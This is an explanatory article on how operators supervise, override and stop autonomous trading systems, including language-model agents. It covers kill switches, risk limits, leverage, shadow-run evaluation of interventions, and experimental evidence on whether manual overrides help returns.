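# Human intervention, incident response and risk tolerance in live autonomous trading systems

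## What can people still change once a trading system runs on its own?

An autonomous trading system is software that decides on orders and sends them to a market without a person approving each one. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms have run such systems for decades, mostly on fixed rules or statistical models. In a newer type, the language-model agent, a large language model picks the action from a text description of the market, the account and its instructions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes such an agent as a loop that takes in market information, combines it with stored experience, reasons about it to choose a candidate trade, turns that into an order within its risk constraints, and carries the outcome into the next round.

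An autonomous trading system still has an operator, the person or team with authority to configure, pause, overrule or stop it while it is live. An intervention is any action by the operator that changes what the system does or is allowed to do. This includes lowering the maximum order size, even if no order ever comes near the new limit, but excludes watching a screen.

### One order, from signal to position

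*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent of the same name and includes its example strategy file for trading shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. One rule is to buy $8,000 worth if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Another, a stop-loss to limit losses, is to sell all the shares if the price falls below $170.

Before the system can trade, someone has to put money in the account, and the operator has to activate the strategy and set the caps on orders, which no one else can do. During market hours, the software compares each rule with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Suppose the price is $200 and the buying condition is true. The software draws up an order for 40 shares, and code then checks the order against the caps on order value and trades per day.

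The next stage is an approval gate, where a proposed action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. The operator's screen shows the price that triggered the rule, the current price, and the difference between them. If Nvidia has risen to $212 in the meantime, the operator can see that the reason for buying no longer applies. If the operator accepts, the order goes to the broker, and the operator can generally still cancel it until it fills. After that, the account holds a position of 40 shares, and the operator can no longer cancel the purchase, only sell the shares at whatever price the market then offers.

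The same file can mark a rule "auto" instead of "confirm", in which case the order still goes through the code checks but no person reviews it. Fixed code triggers the rule either way, and the language model mainly proposes changes to the rules each night.

Other designs involve the model in every decision. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' own cryptocurrency. Each call to the model had to return exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Users could not pick individual trades, but they could add funds, withdraw idle funds, change settings, pause the agent or close it out.

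Professional systems often don't require a person to approve each order either. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012), in *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, quote a manager whose "predictor" might call for 10,000 shares of a stock. A separate program then works out how to buy them at the least cost. If it splits the purchase into 100 orders of 100 shares, all 100 can be completed before anyone has read the first. People at that firm, whom the manager called "anti-traders", step in when the market behaves oddly or a connection fails, and wind the position down until they know what is going on. Another interviewee described traders who constantly adjust how much weight the model gives to each input.

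### Six kinds of intervention

Everything an operator does along that path falls into one of six categories, which the table applies to a $10,000 account. The last column matters as much as the example because operators can easily overestimate how much an intervention affects.

| Intervention | Example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting an action | The agent proposes to buy $2,000 of a stock and the operator rejects the order | The reasoning behind the proposal, which may produce it again tomorrow |
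| Overriding a trade | The agent has bought the stock and the operator sells it | The agent's instructions, under which it may buy the stock back |
| Changing a rule or instruction | The operator moves a stop-loss from $170 to $180 | Existing positions, until the price reaches the new level |
| Changing a risk limit | The operator raises the cap on one order from $2,000 to $4,000 | The method by which the system chooses trades |
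| Adding or withdrawing capital | The operator withdraws $5,000 of idle cash | Rules written as percentages, so that a 20% order shrinks from $2,000 to $1,000 |
| Stopping the system | The operator cancels three open orders and blocks new ones | Positions the account already holds |

An override is an intervention that replaces or reverses a particular decision by the system, or dismisses a warning. Clicking past an alert is therefore an override, as is selling what the agent has just bought. Turning an approval gate on or off is a rule change, because it alters which actions the system can take without human approval.

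Stopping needs the most care. A kill switch stops new orders and cancels outstanding ones, but it does not by itself close positions. The British rules that require investment firms to have one, in a chapter headed *Resilience of Trading Systems*, likewise cover only the cancellation of unexecuted orders. If an account holds 500 shares at $20 and has three open buy orders, the kill switch cancels the orders but leaves the $10,000 position. A fall in the price to $19 would then lose $500. Pausing a strategy can leave the operator more exposed than using a kill switch. AllPath's rules engine monitors only active strategies, so pausing one also turns off its stop-loss.

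### Limits, leverage and loss

A risk limit is a ceiling on position size, loss, leverage or order value. The sample rule book in *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of trading agents in changing markets, caps any single order at 20% of the account's equity, or $2,000 on a $10,000 account. Under the same rules, the agent should keep between 5% and 15% of the account in cash, but may hold more if it identifies a market-wide downturn. The cash rule works as an instruction, since the agent judges whether the exception applies. A limit that leaves the agent no such judgement has to be enforced by code outside the model. Barton and colleagues used both kinds of control on trade size. A "trade size" slider changed the text that the model read, and the software separately rejected any trade above a maximum size, regardless of the model's output.

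The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, an enforcement decision against a bank's trading arm, distinguishes two kinds of limit: hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which the trader can. If a firm sets a soft block at $50,000 per order and a hard block at $200,000, an order for $80,000 triggers a warning that the trader can dismiss, while an order for $250,000 is blocked outright.

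Leverage is the size of a position divided by the capital behind it. An account with $10,000 at 5 times leverage holds a position of $50,000. If the price moves 10% the wrong way, the position loses $5,000, which is half the capital. In general:

share of capital lost = leverage × adverse price move

At 5 times leverage, a 20% move against the position loses all the money in the account. The risk also grows as the price falls. After a 10% fall, an account that started with $10,000 has $5,000 behind a position now worth $45,000, so its leverage has risen from 5 to 9 without any new trades. Withdrawals also raise leverage. If the operator takes $5,000 out of a $10,000 account with a $20,000 position, its leverage rises from 2 to 4.

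The lender or exchange does not wait for the capital to reach zero. Liquidation is the forced closing of a leveraged position because its losses have used up the required collateral. If the exchange requires capital worth at least 5% of the position, the $50,000 position above reaches that line after a fall of about 15.8%, when roughly $2,100 remains behind $42,100 of assets. (Barton and colleagues also use "liquidation" for an owner's own decision to sell everything, which is a different event.)

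Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. An account that starts at $10,000, climbs to $12,000 and drops to $9,000 has lost 10% of the original money, but its drawdown is 25%. Designers often tie automatic controls to drawdown, but these controls do quite different things. Under the *LiveMACE* rule book, too large a drawdown within one day cancels all active orders and suspends the agent's permission to trade. In AllPath, it lets trading continue but sends the agent's changes to its own strategies back to an approval gate until the operator resets the control.

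Trading costs are measured in basis points. A basis point is 0.01%, or $1 on a $10,000 order. The fee in DX Terminal Pro was 230 basis points (2.3%) per trade, or $230 on an order of that size. Leverage multiplies costs as well as losses. A charge of 10 basis points on a $50,000 position backed by $10,000 of capital is $50, or 0.5% of that capital.

### Microseconds, minutes and days

The fastest trading algorithms react to a price change in microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen. In that time, a program that acts every 10 microseconds can act 25,000 times. Many language-model agents, however, work on a scale of minutes. Barton and colleagues, for example, called each agent's model 12 to 15 times an hour.

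People who have to think about a decision take even longer. Zhang logged how long the operator took to answer six of the agent's proposals to change its own strategies. The median was 8.8 hours, and the range was 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, with the longest delay spanning a weekend. Six decisions by one person are too few for a precise figure, but hours rather than minutes seems about right for someone who is away at night and on weekends.

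These gaps limit how people can supervise a trading system. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for $1,000. Even if an operator does well and stops the program within a minute of the fault starting, it will already have sent 60,000 orders worth $60 million. A $500,000 limit on total purchases would have stopped it after half a second. At these speeds, people can supervise the program during the event only through limits they set beforehand, perhaps months earlier, and the operator is left to repair the damage afterwards.

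Limits set beforehand can miss problems that nobody foresaw. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that if a kill switch is triggered by particular events, somebody has to anticipate and specify those events in advance. This is hard to do. For example, a seemingly prudent cap of $2,000 per order would have let through all 60,000 of the faulty program's orders.

The operator of a slower agent can either approve each action or supervise from outside. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes approval before every consequential action, review after the fact, and a mixed arrangement in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. Approval lets the operator reject a trade before money moves, but it slows the agent to the operator's pace. An agent that proposed a trade every five minutes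 around the clock would send the operator 288 requests a day, which would take nearly five hours to review at a minute each. An operator who supervises from outside sets the limits, watches the account and steps in when something looks wrong. The agent keeps its speed, but the operator usually learns of a bad trade only after the agent has made it.

An agent that needs a person to approve every order is not, strictly, an autonomous trading system. At the American brokerage Robinhood, manual approval of each trade is on by default, but the customer can change that setting at any time, according to Robinhood (2026), so the same agent can become autonomous and then go back to needing approval in one afternoon.

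### Trading firms and private accounts

The evidence on interventions comes from two settings with different operators. In a trading firm, the operator is a group. Researchers build the models, programmers maintain them, traders adjust them during the day, and risk and compliance staff set limits that the traders cannot lift. Beunza and colleagues interviewed fourteen senior people at funds, banks and trading venues in late 2011. The technology they describe is now old, but their account of how knowledge is divided is probably less dated. In one firm, each researcher knew only his own models and only one or two people could see all of them, so whoever has to stop such a system may not know why it is trading.

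An individual with an agent does all of these jobs alone. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in late September that the brokerage was opening built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, and that eToro, Public and Coinbase already let users connect their own agents. By then, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents. Roberts writes that these agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure counts uses of its tools, including price lookups, so the number of trades must be smaller.

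The controls on offer are a simple version of a firm's. The agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time. When the company first let in outside agents in May, Robinhood (2026) also promised that customers could disable them instantly. But its help page, *Trading with your agent*, warns that such strategies may be hard to watch or stop in real time, and makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent and for every trade. A customer with a private account can also double a limit without a second person's approval.

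Evidence from either setting also depends on whether the money was real. AllPath's agent traded on a paper account, which uses live prices but simulated money, whereas users of DX Terminal Pro put in their own funds. Zhang, who was also the AllPath agent's operator, concedes that only attention and pride were at stake, and that a person under financial stress might be more vigilant or might overrule the agent out of anxiety.

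Simulated money can also be used in a shadow run, which simulates what the system would have done without the intervention. (Zhang's "shadow account" is different. It is a ledger that mirrors the operator's real holdings and never sends an order.) For example, an operator closes every position at noon, stops the system and keeps $10,000 in cash. A copy of the system continues from the old positions in simulation and ends the day at $9,700, so by this measure the operator's decision saved $300.

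## How can anyone tell whether an intervention helped?

Once an operator closes a position, nobody can observe what it would have earned if the operator had left it alone. The usual substitute is a shadow run, which gives the value of the intervention as:

value of intervention = actual result − result of the shadow run

Both results should cover the whole account up to the same end time, after costs, with open positions valued at current prices. The evaluator should choose the end time in advance. If a stock falls 5% in the hour after the operator sells it but is 3% above the sale price a week later, the sale looks good after an hour and bad after a week.

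### Building a shadow run

At the moment of the intervention, the software saves the system's positions, open orders, cash and limits, and for a language-model agent also its instructions and stored memory. A copy of the system starts from this saved state under the old settings and receives the same prices and news as the live account. A simulator determines which of the copy's orders would have been filled, and at what price, and subtracts the fees.

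A program with fixed rules makes the same trades every time it receives the same data, so one copy is enough. Language models are less consistent. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models trade directly and got different sequences of buys and sells from the same model on identical data, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded trading situations three times at temperature 0.6 in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a later paper from DX Research Group (DXRG), the laboratory behind DX Terminal Pro. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90–95%, though the test didn't let the models stay out of the market. In a live account, one different choice also changes the cash and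 positions the model has when it makes every later choice.

A single shadow run shows only one of many things the agent might have done. Suppose the real account ends the day at $10,000, and five copies of the agent that ran without the intervention end at $9,200, $9,700, $9,900, $10,300 and $10,400. The copies average $9,900, so the best estimate is that the intervention gained $100. But an evaluator who had run only one copy could have reported anything from a gain of $800 to a loss of $400.

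The actual result is also a single draw from many possible results, because the agent usually goes on making decisions after the operator steps in. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with this by replaying simulated back-office tasks, such as issuing refunds, with and without a correction. The researchers restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate from the first. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the correction and once out of five without it, the correction's estimated effect is 60 percentage points rather than 80. This works well because their environment is deterministic and they could check that each restored state matched the record, but nobody can restore a live market to an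 earlier state.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

The copy trades at recorded prices, which the real account may have helped to set. Suppose an operator sells 10,000 shares of a thinly traded stock, and the sale pushes the price from $20 down to $19.80, where it stays. The operator receives an average of $19.90 per share, or $199,000. The copy still holds the shares, which are worth $198,000 at the recorded price, so the sale seems to have gained $1,000. But without the sale, the price would have stayed at $20 and the shares would be worth $200,000, so the sale actually lost $1,000.

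Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, define a trade's market impact as the price with the trade minus what the price would have been without it. Their method keeps the underlying random events the same in both versions, so that only the market's response to the trade differs. If the market without the trade were simulated afresh, the two price paths would also differ for unrelated reasons. The result still depends on their model of how other traders respond. An evaluator can ignore impact for a $2,000 order in a large company's shares, but not for DX Terminal Pro, where 1,544 agents bought the same small token within one hour.

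A shadow run can also include trades that would never have happened. A limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better, joins a queue behind earlier orders at the same price. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) explains that incoming trades must use up the orders ahead before they reach it. Suppose other buyers are waiting for 5,000 shares at $20 when the copy places a buy order for 500. Sellers deliver 3,000 shares at that price, and then the price rises to $21. A crude simulator would fill the copy's order because the stock traded at $20, and would record a $500 profit, although 2,000 shares were still ahead of it. Such errors tend to overstate the copy's performance, because a buy order is most likely to go unfilled when the price is about to rise.

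The simulator's details can determine whether an intervention appears to have helped. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes a simulator with realistic costs and market impact, in which profits became highly sensitive to how a strategy executed its orders. The software behind DXRG's paper accounts is much simpler. It fills orders at the current price, charges nothing for holding a leveraged position, and liquidates positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. In a shadow run on that software, a position could recover from a fall that would have liquidated it on the exchange, which would make closing it early look less useful than it was.

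An intervention can also change the agent's later trades. Suppose an operator closes a $2,000 position that would have lost another $200. Judged by that position alone, the operator saved $200. But the agent then puts the $2,000 into another stock, which it could not otherwise have afforded, and loses $300. For the account as a whole, the intervention cost $100. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, says that when capital limits or delays change later trades, researchers have to rerun the strategy as well as recalculate the original list of trades. The agents described in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) can look up the outcomes of past trades before choosing the next one, so a closure could also influence their decisions for weeks.

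### Ten early closures

Suppose an operator closes ten positions early, far enough apart that the effects don't overlap. Shadow runs give these values:

| Number of closures | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −$1,000 | −$7,000 |
| 2 | +$1,500 | +$3,000 |
| 1 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| **10** | | **+$6,000** |

Three of the ten closures helped, and the ten together left the operator $6,000 ahead, an average gain of $600 each. The median closure lost $1,000, and without the largest gain the operator would be $4,000 behind.

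Whether this operator should keep closing positions early depends on how often a closure saves $10,000. The other nine closures lost $444 each on average, so closing early breaks even if roughly one closure in 23 saves that much. Ten closures are far too few to estimate this rate. If the true rate were one in 50, the operator would lose about $236 per closure in the long run, but would still have an 18% chance of at least one $10,000 save in the first ten.

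An operator might reasonably accept interventions that lose a little money on average if they protect against large losses. A $10,000 loss on a $12,000 account leaves $2,000, which would have to grow sixfold to recover. An operator who closes positions for this reason should compare the largest drawdown or the number of liquidations with and without the interventions, as well as the average return. They should also state this purpose beforehand, because otherwise an operator who has simply lost money can claim afterwards that the aim was protection.

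In DXRG's second group of agents, called DXAP, a small share of positions accounted for most of the average improvement from an exit rule. Users created these agents to trade leveraged contracts on the exchange Hyperliquid between June and August 2026, mostly on paper accounts that started with $10,000. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits from 6,400 positions with a fixed rule that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position. About 60% of that improvement came from the 205 positions (3.2% of the total) that had ended in liquidation. Without them, the improvement was 16.6 basis points. All 16 exit rules they tested still lost money, and the best lost 9.5 basis points per position.

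*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how someone should use a limited number of overrides. If most overrides gain a little and a few gain a great deal, the best policy is to wait for the exceptional cases. If the gains are all similar, it is better to use overrides earlier and more routinely. The model is set in homelessness services, and its caseworker sees the gain before deciding and can never do harm by overriding. Trading operators also have limited attention, but they don't know the gain in advance and their overrides can do harm. Waiting for exceptional cases only works if they can recognise them. In the example, the seven closures that cost $1,000 each are part of what the operator loses by being unable to tell which cases are exceptional.

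### Unusual days and bad weeks

Comparing days with interventions to days without them is no substitute for the simulation. The comparison is subject to selection bias because people intervene in unusual markets. Suppose an account loses $500 on average on days when the operator steps in and gains $50 on other days. The interventions may have cost $550 a day, or they may have turned $900 losses into $500 losses.

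Matching days by market conditions helps, but probably not enough. *Q-OIL* (2026) examines when people take over from an automated system, though not in trading. The system's current action was about as good when people took over as at other times, but they tended to step in after progress had stalled or gone backwards. If trading operators do the same, two days with identical markets are still not comparable when one follows a week of losses.

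Regression to the mean is a further problem when operators intervene after losses. An unusually bad result is usually part bad luck, which tends not to repeat. Suppose a system earns $20 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $500, and each day's result is independent of the last. The operator cuts its position sizes after any day worse than −$800. If results follow a bell curve, that happens about one day in 20, and the average loss on those days is about $1,010. The system would earn $20 on average the next day even if the operator did nothing, so a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement of about $1,030 that had nothing to do with the operator.

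A shadow run accounts for recoveries that would have happened without the intervention, because the untouched copy recovers too. If the copy keeps losing, the cause was more likely a real fault or a lasting change in the market. Selection bias is harder to remove because the operator chooses when to intervene. A shadow run can show whether interventions helped at those moments, but not whether the same operator should intervene more often or whether someone else would choose equally good moments.

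### How much evidence is there?

Barton and colleagues list 17 rules of method, each adopted after a retraction or a failed claim of their own. One is to treat the market day, rather than the trade, as the unit of evidence. Positions opened on the same day are exposed to the same price moves, so confidence intervals calculated from individual positions came out about 2.5 times too narrow. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, six of their positions carried about as much information as one independent position. If the operator in the example made all ten closures during one afternoon's crash, those closures are closer to one observation than to ten.

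Naja and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a record of 2,627 trades by four agents, 18% of them with real orders. They drew whole calendar days at random, with repeats, and recalculated the average result, doing this 4,000 times to see how much the average varied. This gives a more realistic interval, but it can't add market conditions that the record lacks. The record covered 208 days, with only 34 of high volatility and just one large fall and recovery, so an operator's good results in that fall are evidence from a single crash, however many trades it involved.

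Another of DXRG's rules is to compare identical groups to find the noise floor, the size of difference that chance alone can produce. Agents running on byte-for-byte identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart, so DXRG treats any smaller difference as noise. Other operators would have to measure the noise floor for their own fleets.

Small changes in timing also affect results. DXRG ran identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in each of three comparisons one version made money and the other lost it (−$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, +$9 and −$75). If an operator seems to have gained $50 by closing a position at 10:00, the whole gain may be due to chance timing.

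Averaging results from several copies of an agent reduces the noise from the agent itself. In *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same model. The benchmark's estimated reliability, the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between models, was 0.893 for an average of five runs and 0.944 for ten. All the runs used the same simulated world, so these figures don't include variation due to which market an agent happens to face.

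Researchers who don't have identical groups to compare can shuffle the group labels instead. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) randomly reassigned the labels of 50 accounts 20,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. The paper cautions that accounts that interact are not independent, so the method understates the noise.

A fair comparison also needs groups that traded on the same dates. DXRG twice claimed that only one group of agents was profitable, and both claims failed this check within an hour. In the record that Naja and colleagues analysed, one agent opened its last position on 11 August, so it took no new positions during bitcoin's sharp rise on 19–21 August, while another traded throughout. Similarly, if the supervised accounts in a comparison all opened in July 2026, they missed June's 20% fall in bitcoin, and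 their better results may have nothing to do with supervision.

Counting only closed positions can also make a helpful early closure look harmful. If the operator closes a position at a $300 loss while the copy still holds the same position at a $700 loss, the evaluator counts only the $300 loss. The operator then looks worse than the copy, even though closing early saved $400.

Repeated checking can mislead too. As DXRG's data accumulated, one p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first or last reading would have reported a statistically significant effect. An operator who values closures after an hour, a day and a week, then reports the best of the three, makes a similar mistake.

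Published research on trading agents rarely meets these standards. Xu and colleagues checked whether studies reported the variation across at least three complete runs, and whether they either kept the choice of a configuration separate from its final test or corrected for that choice. None of the 16 studies to which these criteria applied fully met both.

### Randomising the right to intervene

The most convincing approach is to choose at random which interventions take effect. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two such experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them. The first experiment covered the half of overrides with the worst predicted effect on profit margins. For 15 days, the company blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products, without telling the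 managers who proposed them, and profits on those products rose. The second experiment blocked all overrides for randomly chosen products and found no significant average effect on profit, although blocking the overrides with better predicted effects reduced profits.

Kesavan and Kushwaha, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), report a similar split at a car-parts retailer whose buyers could overrule a tool that recommended which products to drop. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for new products, perhaps because buyers had information from suppliers that wasn't in the data.

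A trading platform could run the same kind of trial. The software would carry out a random half of operators' requests to close a position and leave the other positions open. The positions left open would show what happens without the intervention, including real fills and market impact. Operators would have to agree to this in advance, and the trial would have to exempt kill switches and any closure meant to stop a faulty program or prevent a liquidation. It therefore couldn't measure the effect of intervening in emergencies, where intervention may matter most.

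The platform could instead randomise who has the right to override. A laboratory market experiment has already varied the right to halt trading robots, and Zhang compared two approval policies for AllPath's agent. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions, decision-makers, or clusters of decision-makers. Randomising decisions produces the most observations, but operators who know that half their requests will fail may start making more of them. Each blocked closure also changes the cash available for the next trade. Randomising accounts largely avoids both problems. If the two groups trade on the same days, most market movements also cancel out of the comparison.

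The analysis should include every account that had the right to intervene, even if its owner never used it, because dropping those accounts would reintroduce selection bias. Including them dilutes the average effect, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose an intervention is worth $600 on average and the operator steps in on one day in ten, so the right to intervene is worth $60 a day. If daily results have a standard deviation of $500, the trial needs about 1,100 days in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One account that randomly switched between having the right and not having it would take almost nine years. A platform could collect the same number of account-days from 450 accounts in a week, but if that week was quiet, the trial would provide little evidence of what operators are worth in a crash.

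## Do manual overrides raise or lower returns?

The usual advice to people who run trading models is to leave them alone. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) opens by quoting the trader E. P. Chan, who says "it is seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however bad the market looks. The paper's experiment varied whether participants could halt their trading robots, but its design can't show whether halting raised returns. The rest of the evidence is also indirect, but it gives some idea of which overrides are likely to lose money.

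### Discipline and information

One reason to leave a system alone is that a test on past prices is a guide to future results only if the live system makes the trades that the tested strategy would have made. An operator who tests a strategy on ten years of prices and then skips the live trades that look frightening is running a different strategy, which nobody has tested.

Even small manual changes can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a strategy loses $100 on each of six trades and gains $250 on each of four others, for a total profit of $400. If a nervous operator closes each winning trade as soon as it is $120 ahead, the same ten trades lose $120 in total.

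The argument for manual overrides is that an operator may have relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose a program buys any share that falls 10% in a day, because most such falls have partly reversed in the past. If a company admits that its accounts were false and its shares fall 10%, the program buys them. An operator who has read the announcement knows that past falls are a poor guide to this one.

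Markets also change in ways that make old rules unprofitable. *Human vs. Machine* (Liaudinskas, 2022) cites evidence from Abis that algorithmic portfolio managers have a greater capacity to learn than human managers but are less flexible in recessions. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* suggests that the necessary "stupidity" of very fast algorithms limits how far firms can automate trading. An algorithm that must act within microseconds has no time to interpret a news story.

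*Trading robots and financial markets trading solutions*, a review of laboratory studies, concludes that people generally earn slightly less than robots, except when markets are unstable or the robots are slow. That comparison doesn't show whether a robot does better with a person in charge of it, which is what an operator needs to know. The review found no laboratory experiments on the biases that arise when people and robots interact.

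Whether an override raises returns depends largely on how well the operator can tell real danger from a market that only looks bad. Suppose closing a position saves $500 when the danger is real and gives up $60 of profit when it isn't. The operator breaks even if the danger is real in about 11% of closures. An operator who closes after every sharp fall and is right 5% of the time loses an average of $32 per closure, while one who acts only on news that the model doesn't receive and is right half the time gains an average of $220. A falling price is a weak reason to override because the model already uses it as an input.

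### A laboratory market with robots

Asparouhova and colleagues used a market that Smith, Suchanek and Williams designed in 1988, in which bubbles form regularly even though the instructions give the asset's value. They recruited 137 people at the University of Melbourne and Monash University, who traded a single stock over 15 periods, nearly always in sessions of eight. After each period, every share paid a dividend of $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 in experimental money, each equally likely and averaging $0.50. After the last dividend, the stock was worthless. A share was therefore worth $7.50 at the start (15 × $0.50) and $0.50 less in each later period.

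Half of the participants started with 20 shares and $100, and the other half with 12 shares and $160, so everyone's holdings were worth $250. At the end, the researchers converted each person's experimental cash into Australian dollars, so participants were trading for real money, but only tens of dollars.

In 13 of the 17 sessions, participants could also launch simple robots. They chose a price and whether the robot should buy, sell or do both. A "maker" robot kept an order standing at the chosen price for others to accept, while a "taker" robot waited and traded when someone else's order met its price. Participants could go on trading by hand while a robot was running. The sessions differed in how much control people had over their robots:

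| Type of session | Sessions | Could participants halt a robot? | Trades per period | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual trading only | 4 | No robots available | 33.7 | $1.79 |
| Optional robots, free to halt | 7 | At any time | 29.5 | $1.72 |
| Optional robots, no halting | 3 | Only between periods | 20.3 | $2.09 |
| Compulsory robots, no halting | 3 | Only between periods | 44.7 | $1.61 |

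In the compulsory sessions, participants paid a penalty if they didn't launch a robot within a set time.

The researchers expected robots to bring prices closer to the stock's value, because people who have to set a robot's price in advance would think harder about what the stock is worth. They expected the largest improvement where participants chose to use a robot and then couldn't halt it. Neither prediction held up. In every type of session, prices typically began below the stock's value, reached it around period 5, rose furthest above it around period 10 and came back down by the end.

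The differences in the table's last column are not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out large effects. For optional robots that participants couldn't halt, the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from prices about $0.24 closer to the stock's value than under manual trading to prices $0.83 further away. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 15 periods of a session as separate observations although the same people traded in all of them. The compared sessions also took place years apart, with all four manual sessions in 2017 and all six sessions without halting in 2022 and 2023.

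Robots did make early trading rougher. Until about period 10, trading was more expensive in robot sessions because the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider. Flash crashes and surges, which the researchers defined as price changes more than two standard deviations from the session's average, were especially common in the first period. In one session where halting was allowed, participants kept stopping robots and starting new ones, launching 35 in that period with only five active at any one time, and prices jumped around as they did so. Across all periods, however, only the sessions where robots were compulsory had significantly more crashes and surges than the manual ones, which suggests that requiring robots did more harm than allowing them.

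Manual orders may have steadied the market. The odds that a trade was part of a flash crash were about 65% lower if at least one side had placed its order by hand. But small manual orders that traded immediately roughly doubled the odds of a surge. People may simply have held back while prices were crashing, which would explain the lower crash odds even if manual orders did nothing to prevent crashes.

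### Who earned more

Comparing average earnings between sessions can't show whether the right to halt a robot is worth anything. Trading moved cash and shares between participants without creating any, so they could gain from trading only at each other's expense. Apart from luck with the dividends, average earnings were therefore fixed by design at about $250 in every session, and would have been the same even if the right to halt had made everyone a better trader.

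Asparouhova and colleagues looked at differences between individuals. Earnings ranged from $51 to $413, with a standard deviation of $70. No measure of robot use was significantly correlated with earnings by itself. But in an analysis of 90 participants that accounted for how many orders each person submitted, people who launched more robots earned more, by 1.78 per launch, and people who left more of their trading to robots earned less, by 72 for every 50-percentage-point increase in the robots' share. (The paper gives both amounts in cents, but they are probably experimental dollars, since an effect of 72 cents would be almost impossible to detect when earnings varied so much.) The participants who did best thus used robots while continuing to trade by hand.

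This doesn't prove that intervening by hand raised their earnings, because the participants chose how to trade. The researchers suggest that people with the skill to launch the right robot at the right time may also be better at manual trading. Suppose five skilled participants would each earn $300 with any mix of tools, and five less skilled ones would each earn $200. If only the skilled ones combine robots with manual trading, the participants who combine them will earn $100 more than the others even though the combination adds nothing.

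Success could also have led participants to mix robots with manual orders. The platform rejected buy orders from people who had run out of cash and sell orders from people who had run out of shares. Participants who made money early could keep using both methods, while those who had lost money may have had fewer options.

Manual trades weren't necessarily overrides, either. If a participant's robot is buying at $4 and the participant sells a share by hand at $6, the sale adds a trade but doesn't reverse any of the robot's decisions. Participants intervened often where they could. In an average period they launched 11.2 robots and halted 9.4, and they replaced the halted robot with a different one only about one time in nine. They also tended to halt more robots after periods when prices were further from the stock's value, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. But the earnings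 analysis counted only launches, so it can't show whether the halts were well timed. Giving a random half of the participants in each market the right to halt robots would come closer to an answer.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

An operator who closes a position early has to decide on the spot whether to take a gain or accept a loss, and people tend to find the gain easier to take. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning positions too soon and hold losing ones too long. Liaudinskas, in *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading*, measures it as:

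disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

A trader realises a gain or loss by closing the position. A trader who has realised 60% of the day's gains but only 40% of the day's losses by the time the market closes has a disposition effect of 20 percentage points.

The data cover trading in 2016 and 2017 on the Copenhagen stock exchange, which labelled each account as human or algorithmic. The main comparison is between 126 people and 52 algorithms that traded about equally often with their institutions' own money, most of them for large international banks. By the end of the day, the people had realised 22% of their gains and 14% of their losses on average, a disposition effect of 8.9 percentage points before rounding. The algorithms had realised 32% of their gains and 30% of their losses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

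The size of the effect depends on which traders are compared. In the 2022 version, which matched traders differently, people realised 28% of gains and 17% of losses, while algorithms realised 34% and 33%. In both versions, people show a clear effect and algorithms as a group show none.

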